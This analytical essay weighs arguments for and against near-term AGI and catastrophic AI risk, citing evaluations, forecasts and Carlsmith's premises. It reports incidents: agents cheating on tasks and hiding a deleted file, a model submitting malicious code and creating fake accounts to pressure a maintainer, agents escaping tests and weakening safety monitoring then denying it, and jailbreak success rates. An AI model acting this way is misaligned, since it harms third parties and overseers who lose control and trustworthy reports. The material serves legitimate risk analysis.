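METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is fast progress, but the grades are coarse, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A design can also presumably pass the bar without being one METR's staff would want to use.

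The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) test measures the same kind of judgment more finely, and METR (2026) used it in September to assess Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The test contains 560 short texts that take a position on a disputed subject such as decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument for qualities such as correctness and strength, and the model being tested rates the same arguments. The research group Epoch AI explains that the model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. This scoring doesn't require anyone to settle whether the original position is right. Because the experts often disagree with each other, a perfect judge would score only about 85.

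*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines LMCA with two smaller tests, one of logical consistency and one of decision theory. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the LMCA ceiling about a year later.

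That is a serious reply to the sceptic. Models' judgment lags behind their mathematics, but it is improving, and if the trend continues the lag is only a year or two. But rating someone else's argument is easier than coming up with a good one, and the index doesn't yet measure the ability to write them. One researcher, Cooper, also rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could score higher by learning Cooper's taste.

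A harder test of research taste gave a worse result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the agreed answer 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%, which is below the human rate and possibly no better than chance.

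Evidence from paid work is messier but perhaps more informative. OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

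Fitting METR's time-horizon curve to these data puts the agents' 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The fit is rough because each month has only two points. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam, who used the same OpenAI data, worked with an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. So by October the agents could do much longer jobs half the time, but they remained unreliable on short ones. Some of those short jobs may have been impossible as set or depended on something only the researcher knew. Still, an employer can hardly replace a worker with an agent that fails at one in five 15-minute jobs.

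Not all of the failures involve judgment. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users, even though a computer can test much of that code. Ease of checking therefore explains only part of the unevenness, and better practice tasks might fix some of the rest.

This reason for delay would be much weaker if METR adopted an evaluation designed by an AI, or if researchers regularly preferred an AI's proposals to their colleagues' without knowing who wrote them. A steep rise in the 80% horizon inside OpenAI would also count against it, but another record in mathematics would do little to refute it.

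### Steps that AI cannot speed up

Recursive self-improvement could stall if some part of the research stays slow. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with researchers spending 90 on programming and 10 waiting for an experiment to run. If AI did the programming instantly, the project would still take 10 days. That is ten times as fast, but further improvements in programming couldn't shorten it.

In general, if AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest is unchanged,

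speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The share p is measured in time, so a step that is only one of ten items on a project plan may take half of the total time.

| Share of the time automated | AI does that share 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The tasks left over are also likely to be the hardest to automate, since companies automate the easy ones first. The last tenth of tasks could take longer to automate than the first nine tenths.

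The limit holds only if the work that AI doesn't speed up takes as long as before. Researchers can shorten that work by redesigning a project to need fewer slow experiments, or by buying more chips and running the experiments in parallel. The work can also take longer. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord pointed out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI misses the understanding that comes from doing it. People also have many scientific ideas during sleep and breaks, which no model can shorten.

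Even a tenfold speed-up would cut 20 years of research to two. A bottleneck therefore keeps AGI decades away only if it limits the speed-up to about twofold or threefold, or if a great deal of research remains. Bottlenecks are a better argument against an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster than the last, without limit.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled limits how much of the original time could have gone to steps AI couldn't speed up. If AI caused the whole doubling, those steps took at most half of that time, because a larger share would have kept the speed-up below two. If AI caused 80% of it, they took at most 57%. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, similarly writes that a twofold speed-up rules out the strong bottleneck views some economists hold, but that a shortage of computing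 power for experiments could still slow progress a little later. He had always found this version of the bottleneck view the most plausible. Under the formula, a doubling is compatible with an eventual limit of a threefold speed-up, a tenfold one, or no limit at all.

Davidson describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces a more capable model. For an intelligence explosion, the loop must be strong enough to keep accelerating even if the company gets no more chips. METR's report made him think the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, but it changed his mind only slightly about the link from labour to total effort, where chips matter most. He therefore became much more confident that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion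 would follow, which someone can doubt while still accepting an early date for AGI.

Chips could also limit progress less directly, because some improvements to algorithms yield large gains only in very large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company's training runs stopped growing, it would stop finding these gains, and its past rate of progress would be a poor guide to the future. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their runs grow little in that time. He is guessing about how companies work internally, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

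Ord questions whether AI can do all the kinds of thinking that AI progress requires. Much AI research is hill climbing, in which a researcher makes a small change and keeps it if the model improves. Current AI may be able to do that unaided. If hill climbing is enough to reach the most advanced systems, Ord thinks growth could be explosive. But the field has also depended on rare creative ideas, such as connectionism, which proposes building intelligence out of networks of simple units. Ord said in July that AI had not yet shown it could produce ideas like that. He noted that AI could prove mathematical statements people gave it, but it was unclear whether it could tell which questions were worth asking or create a new theory in which to ask them.

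The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later was a far greater achievement than any Ord had as evidence, and it should make sceptics more cautious about claiming what AI can't invent. It doesn't settle his question, though, because a human, Bernhard Riemann, posed the problem in 1859, and a human mathematician worked with Claude on the proof.

Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion. His median date is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were so inclined and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. But he still finds an explosion credible, and he can't rule out such a system within nine months. Cotra calculates that if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. They disagree mainly about whether the speed-up will compound.

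OpenAI has a strong commercial incentive to advertise fast progress, but it also expects some limits on the pace. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) predicts that overall progress won't keep up with those measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company believes it already has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

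Davidson's condition also suggests the right test for a bottleneck. If a company has a roughly constant stock of chips and its models keep improving faster and faster, there is no bottleneck, or the company has not reached it yet. If employees report ever greater help from AI while the overall pace stays at about double, the company has probably hit one. METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, but this shows only that the pace had not hit a limit by October.

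### A shortage of chips or money

For years, companies trained each generation of models with far more computing power than the last. They can't keep doing this forever, because spending that multiplies every year soon exceeds any investor's funds, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. If capability depends mostly on computing power, progress should slow when spending growth slows, and a forecaster who expects that around 2030 has good reason to predict a much later date for AGI.

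The strength of this argument depends on how much of the progress came from the chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in capability in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the company used, so their estimates are poor evidence that it was near the limit of what it could afford.

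How much a halt in the growth of computing power would delay AGI depends on how much of the progress comes from algorithms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that effective computing power (raw computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows eightfold a year, that each doubling raises capability by the same amount, and that AGI is ten years away at this pace. If raw computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold, then halting the growth of computing power cuts the pace to a third, and AGI is 30 years away. If the shares are reversed, as Kaplan's account suggests, the pace falls to two-thirds and AGI is 15 years away.

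That calculation overstates the role of algorithms, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If computing power stopped growing, algorithmic progress would therefore slow too, though the effect would take longer to show. His account also covers only one company, and others may have relied more on scale.

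*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown of this kind for 2026 or 2027, and it still has a year in which to appear.

Companies may also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to their models' pretraining loss, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's record of the measure and discussing its drawbacks as a limit. If loss keeps falling on schedule while spending on training stays flat, the argument from scarce chips will have failed. However, loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning.

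### From invention to ordinary use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that AI will change society slowly. They describe it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they wrote after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, as a case about diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages:

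- Researchers give a model a new capability.
- Companies build products that make the capability useful.
- People learn to use the products and change their habits.
- Organisations, laws and whole industries change to fit.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason before they answer, hardly anyone was using them, and use rose sharply only when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. This was a delay in turning a capability into a product. To help with the next stage, OpenAI sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and directly with farmers. The last stage is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

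Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They do not predict that AI will stop improving, and they say outright that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also do not think self-improvement would speed up the effects, since an AI can't remove an obstacle in a hospital or a ministry by improving its own design. They accept that the effects will eventually be profound and compare AI to electricity.

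Slow diffusion is a strong reason to expect AI to take longer to transform the economy, but a weak reason to expect AGI itself to take longer. An AI company can use its own model for research without customers, a sales force or a change in the law. OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown faster among its researchers than among its other teams, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for them. AGI could therefore exist inside a company while most offices were still learning to use models from three years earlier. Slow diffusion could delay AGI only indirectly, by reducing AI companies' sales and therefore the number of chips they can buy.

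Ord describes another delay, between having an intelligent system and having a useful one. He imagines a superintelligent AI that has learned everything it can inside a data centre, and compares it to the most brilliant graduate who ever lived. It would be the best candidate for any entry-level job, but nobody would make it chief executive of Apple, because it would lack experience of the company and the trust that comes from years of working with people. Ord thinks it might need between six months and 20 years to reach the level of a senior professional, depending on the job. Many copies could pool what they learned, and simulations might replace some of the practice, but the copies would still have to wait for a business cycle to happen before they could experience it.

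Whether this postpones AGI depends on the definition of AGI. A system that can do only junior work fails the LEAP panel's test, which requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, but a superhuman AI researcher might need little experience of anything outside a laboratory. Ord's range for the delay is a guess, running from six months, which would hardly matter, to 20 years, which would give governments a generation to adjust.

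The diffusion argument would be seriously weakened if AI took over senior roles in a cautious, heavily regulated industry within a year or two of becoming able to do them. On capability, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Clear superhuman skill at either would undermine their view that few real-world tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people.

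### The case that imminent AGI is baseless

The reasons for delay given so far are all compatible with AGI coming soon. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the expectation of AGI in the near future "baseless". The paper, by a group of philosophers and computer scientists that includes Julian Togelius, concludes that any rational estimate of the probability of doom should be minuscule.

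Hattiangadi and colleagues criticize a paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that superhuman AI will follow rapidly. They object that the paper never specifies exactly how research must progress for this to happen. Progress in AI draws on new model designs, better hardware, fresh data and suitable training environments, and a bottleneck could appear in any of these or somewhere unforeseen. It could even be conceptual, if an intelligence explosion requires a breakthrough in cognitive science. They also argue that no one knows how to build AGI, since anyone who did would have built it already. The prediction therefore depends on AI systems working out for themselves how to build machines cleverer than people, which people don't know how to do. The ability to write and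 debug code is hardly evidence that AI systems will manage this.

The list of possible bottlenecks is a good reason for doubt. Chan's group should be able to say which steps remain, and if they can't, a forecast of 2028 needs a wide margin of error. But Hattiangadi and colleagues call imminent AGI "highly uncertain" and then treat it as almost impossible, which does not follow. Suppose there are five possible bottlenecks, each with an even chance of blocking AGI until after 2030. If they are independent, the chance that none does is one in 32, or about 3%. If they tend to appear or disappear together, as obstacles in a single field often do, the chance is higher. A government would not call either figure minuscule for an event that might kill a tenth of humanity.

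The lack of a roadmap also doesn't show that AGI is far off. Nobody has a complete plan for an invention until it works, so the same reasoning would have judged every invention far off the day before it was made. Researchers have repeatedly made AI more capable by training larger models for longer, without being able to predict which abilities would emerge. And people who could never have beaten the world chess champion wrote a program that did. Chess is a narrow skill, but the example shows that builders don't have to possess, or even understand, the ability they are trying to produce.

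The essay's claim that there is no evidence was soon outdated, because METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, the day after the essay came out. Sceptics can reasonably object that the report is heavily redacted, or that faster progress on benchmarks isn't progress towards AGI. A better test would be whether an AI system, without a person suggesting the idea, discovers a training method that human researchers had missed and that other companies then adopt.

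### Direction, speed and the appeal to a low prior

The philosopher Dan Williams proposes a more careful form of scepticism. He considers three claims common among people who worry about AI: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon afterwards. He thinks the best sceptical arguments challenge only the speed and scale of these developments, not their direction. Self-improvement may be slower than these people expect, superintelligence more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, but all three may still happen. He finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must allow that their opponents may be right about the speed as well.

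Most of the reasons for delay fit this description. Poor judgment makes AI's abilities uneven, bottlenecks slow self-improvement, and diffusion spreads the transformation over decades. The argument from Hattiangadi and colleagues fits less well, since they see no good evidence that current methods lead to AGI at all.

Being right about direction is also a modest achievement. If someone predicts superintelligence for 2028 and it arrives in 2060, they were right about the direction, but a government that acted on the date would have built the wrong things. The direction has also been easier to predict for technology than for society. Williams cites Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI development up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but add that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed the wrong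 way, as Kokotajlo himself has conceded. Sceptics therefore have some reason to dispute the direction of Williams's third claim too, at least over a few years.

Williams begins his own case for scepticism with the prior, the probability a person should give a claim before looking at the specific evidence. Extraordinary changes are rare, so a prediction of the largest and fastest one in history should start with a low prior, but it is hard to say how low. Agriculture and industry are the usual examples of transformations on this scale. Two in roughly 12,000 years is one in every 600 decades, so a forecaster might give the next decade a prior of 1 in 600. Raising that to 20% would take evidence about 150 times as likely to appear if a transformation is coming as if it isn't. A forecaster who counts only the last three centuries, which contain one such transformation, starts at 1 in 30 and needs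 evidence only about seven times as likely. The prior is twenty times higher with the shorter period, and history does not determine which period to count.

The evidence that AI is becoming more capable is also much stronger than the evidence that it will transform the economy soon. An AI that can finish a week's programming and help to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be surprising if AGI were still a century away, but not in the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, where capabilities advance quickly and society adapts slowly. Such achievements can therefore justify a large change to forecasts of when AGI will exist but a much smaller one to forecasts of when it will transform the economy.

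A forecaster who expects an ordinary future might assume either that next year's AI will resemble this year's or that AI will keep improving at the rate it has since 2019. Steady improvement at that rate soon produces systems that look extraordinary, and forecasters who trusted their sense of what was extraordinary gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by a deadline that it met. The two assumptions have so far led to the same forecast for economic growth and employment, and there the cautious forecasters were right. A low prior is therefore a fair objection to the prediction that the world economy will be unrecognisable within a few years of AGI, but a much weaker objection to an early date for AGI itself.

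## Why advanced AI could be less dangerous

Even if AGI arrives soon, the danger may be low, and how low depends on the kind of harm. In an accident, an AI system does damage that nobody intended, such as deleting files another team needed. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to hurt others. In a loss of human control, the system pursues aims its operators did not give it and resists their attempts to stop it. Evidence that one of these risks is low doesn't show that the others are, since a model that refuses to help anyone build a weapon may still delete the wrong files.

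Some sceptics question where the worry comes from. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. Companies may well profit from seeming to sell something that powerful, but that doesn't affect whether the story is true. To show that the danger is low, a sceptic has to find a weak step in the argument that AI is dangerous.

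### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided that argument into premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered only the risk of losing control of AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

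| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
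| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The first is the probability that advanced AI arrives, so leaving it out gives the danger if it does arrive, which is 7.9%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. If he still gave arrival a 65% probability, his estimate of the danger after arrival had risen above 15%.

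Carlsmith's overall estimate is the product of his premises' probabilities, so a sceptic can lower it a great deal without refuting any premise. Halving the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5 would cut the original 5% to 0.6%. The estimate can also rise quickly. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, he got results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

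### How a long chain can mislead

Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% probability, and if it is easy, each has 30%. Each step averages 60%, so a forecaster who multiplies the averages gets a 22% chance of disaster. The correct answer is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 38%. If the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the later steps are more likely than they looked at the start.

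Carlsmith's probabilities would allow for this if he had fully imagined each earlier premise coming true before estimating the next, which he warns is difficult. Using many premises can also make the final estimate too low, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any premise can't give a chain of ten more than 35%, however strong the case.

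A chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For example, developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that premise 2 requires. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound, even for this one kind of catastrophe, and would add a percentage point or two. His calculation also excludes misuse.

Short arguments have the opposite fault, since they can make it easy to overlook how many things must go wrong. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises (65%, 35% and 20%), which again came to about 5%, though he had deliberately kept the numbers consistent with his earlier estimate. He had reason to suspect that his estimate was too high, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

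### Training may not produce harmful aims

Anyone who thinks AI will be easy to control would naturally dispute Premise 3. Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged the reasoning behind it in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). Companies want systems that get things done, but Grace argues that a system can do this with habits suited to particular situations, without pursuing one overriding aim everywhere. She also doubts that an AI's values must match human values exactly for the result to be good. Image generators learned to draw convincing human faces without anyone writing down what a face is, and an AI might learn human values about as well.

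In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the mathematical theorems some researchers cite do not establish that most aims lead to power-seeking. Even if power is useful for almost any aim, an agent may not seek it, let alone seek enough to disempower humanity. A schoolteacher could do more for pupils with a billion dollars, but few teachers try to get that much money.

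*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) presents the opposing view, held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction. It argues that superintelligent AI is very likely to be goal-oriented and very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Grace's comparison with faces is weakest where training no longer relies on imitation. An image generator learns to copy examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a result, which it may do in a way its developers would not have approved.

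Cheating on tasks is the everyday form of this problem. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios of ordinary work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

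These rates are evidence against the idea that modern training inevitably produces models that cheat, because some developers have nearly eliminated cheating on this test. They are less reassuring about the industry as a whole, since one careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The test also covers small offences. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning sign for higher-stakes work.

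Experimental evidence supports that view. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious people, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated but did not develop the worse behaviour. Small choices in training can have large effects on a model's behaviour, for better or worse, and developers can use this to make models safer only if they know which choices matter.

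A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI set Anthropic's Mythos 5 the exercise of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's public models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst of these, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It did no real-world harm.

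The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulated copies of the exercise to test whether this excuses its behaviour. They found that its reasons for believing in a simulation were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

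*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), published three years before this incident, found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. The behaviour of Mythos 5 comes closer to one, but it was still trying to finish the task that AISI had set, and it sought access to a piece of software, not lasting control over anyone. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence that training can fail to instil respect for limits than that training produces a desire for such control.

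### Intelligence may give less power than assumed

Even an AI with bad aims needs the means to carry them out. Grace points out that humans came to dominate the planet through tools, cooperation and knowledge built up over many generations, not through individual cleverness. Carlsmith concedes much of this. He notes that chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice despite being far more intelligent, and that a person without tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. An AI that wanted to take over would also face people helped by their own AI systems.

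Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues against an intelligence explosion, partly because large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in performance. If he is right, any one system is unlikely to get far ahead of its rivals, which could help contain it. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled weakens his argument, but one doubling is much smaller than the explosion he rejects.

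In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power an AI system gets by setting its permissions, its access to money and machines, and the decisions it can make unsupervised. A highly capable system with few permissions may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that runs an electrical grid.

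Bensinger and colleagues reply that human ability is not a ceiling and that machines can pass it quickly. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to the best. But Go, unlike overthrowing a government, has fixed rules, and a program can practise it millions of times without affecting the outside world.

A takeover might need fewer abilities than the comparison with Go implies. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI who now works at the research organisation Resolution, argues in a *TIME* essay that an AI would need just four types of skill to kill everyone (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking, persuading people to act on its behalf, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. Irving thinks these are very close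 to the abilities that AI companies deliberately train for. In July, Mythos 5 attempted at least two of the four when it attacked a software project and pressured its maintainer.

His list leaves out how an AI would get from having these skills to killing everyone. Governments have all four skills and many trained people, but none could easily exterminate humanity without destroying itself. An AI might do better because it can run as many copies of itself as a government has trained people, and it doesn't need food or clean air. But it would still depend on power stations and chip factories that people maintain.

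The argument from limited power is a fairly good reason to doubt that a single system in a laboratory could suddenly take over, but it is weaker if people hand over power themselves. A company that lets AI agents manage its servers and write most of its code has given them permissions they didn't have to seize. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance holds only while companies and governments keep limiting those permissions even when the limits cost them money.

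### Institutions may notice failures in time

Carlsmith gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expected "warning shots", smaller failures that would alarm people into acting. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would trust an AI with important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones. Self-driving cars offer some support for this view, since Uber sold its programme and Cruise closed its robotaxi service after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

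Advanced AI could be less dangerous if most of its failures are easy to repair, because users and companies would then get many chances to learn. Ordinary AI accidents mostly fit this account. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of 3,607 complaints about AI agents, classes 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. However, nobody has verified the reports, an AI classifier assigned the ratings, and people who had no trouble rarely post about it.

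Attempts to escape human control are a harder test, and several occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then disclosed four hacking incidents and Meta one. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June. On 20 October, ABC News reported two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

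The companies did respond. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three incidents. In August it found a set of records that the search had missed, and a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, and an automatic filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found no other case of similar or greater severity. In all four incidents, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. In AISI's incident, by contrast, AISI had deliberately left the connection on, as it normally did. It has since changed that practice.

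Sceptics can fairly point out that people found these failures and changed their procedures before anyone suffered great harm, but they were slow to do so. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year by prominent advocates of a halt, says that OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May. OpenAI did not tell the public until the end of July, and METR reported in August that matters were worse than the first announcement implied. Two months is more than half the recent doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

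Catching bad behaviour might not be enough to stop it once many agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% did when the record showed that the cheat had succeeded. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The tasks were low-stakes, but the results show why a model that passes a test alone may behave worse in a team.

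All the corrections in 2026 depended on records that people could read. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The institutional argument is strong for failures that are visible and reversible. But premise 5 requires a failure in which an AI hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it, and institutions could not correct that in time.

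### Defenders may gain as much as attackers

Any AI that helps a criminal find a security flaw in a bank's software can help the bank find it first. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point as part of a wider argument that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model. A model that drafts an email usually can't tell whether the sender is a marketing department or a fraudster, because the text may be identical. Email filters, browsers and banks have more context and can block the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

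Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), used simple models to study what happens when both sides improve together. Take a program with n hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The expected number that attackers find and defenders miss is

open flaws = n × p × (1 − p)

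Suppose attackers and defenders each have an independent chance p of finding any given software flaw. Out of 100 flaws, attackers will find about 9 that defenders miss when p is 10%, 25 when it is 50%, and only 1 when it is 99%. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once they can repair nearly everything. The calculation assumes that defenders have equally good tools and that every user installs the repairs. Anthropic tries to meet the first condition by restricting who can use its most capable hacking model. The public version has strong safeguards, while organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity can apply for the less restricted one (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The second condition is harder to meet, because hospitals and small firms often run old software for years.

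Safeguards inside the model are improving as well. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold increase in the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules, from minutes for one model to several hours for a model one generation later. The testers still found a way past every system they tested. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Narayanan and Kapoor would take such figures as support for their view that society shouldn't rely on the model to refuse.

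Biology is the strongest counterexample. A software company can patch millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to make a new one. If later models can replace those experts, attackers could gain much more quickly than defenders, unless the defenders have already prepared.

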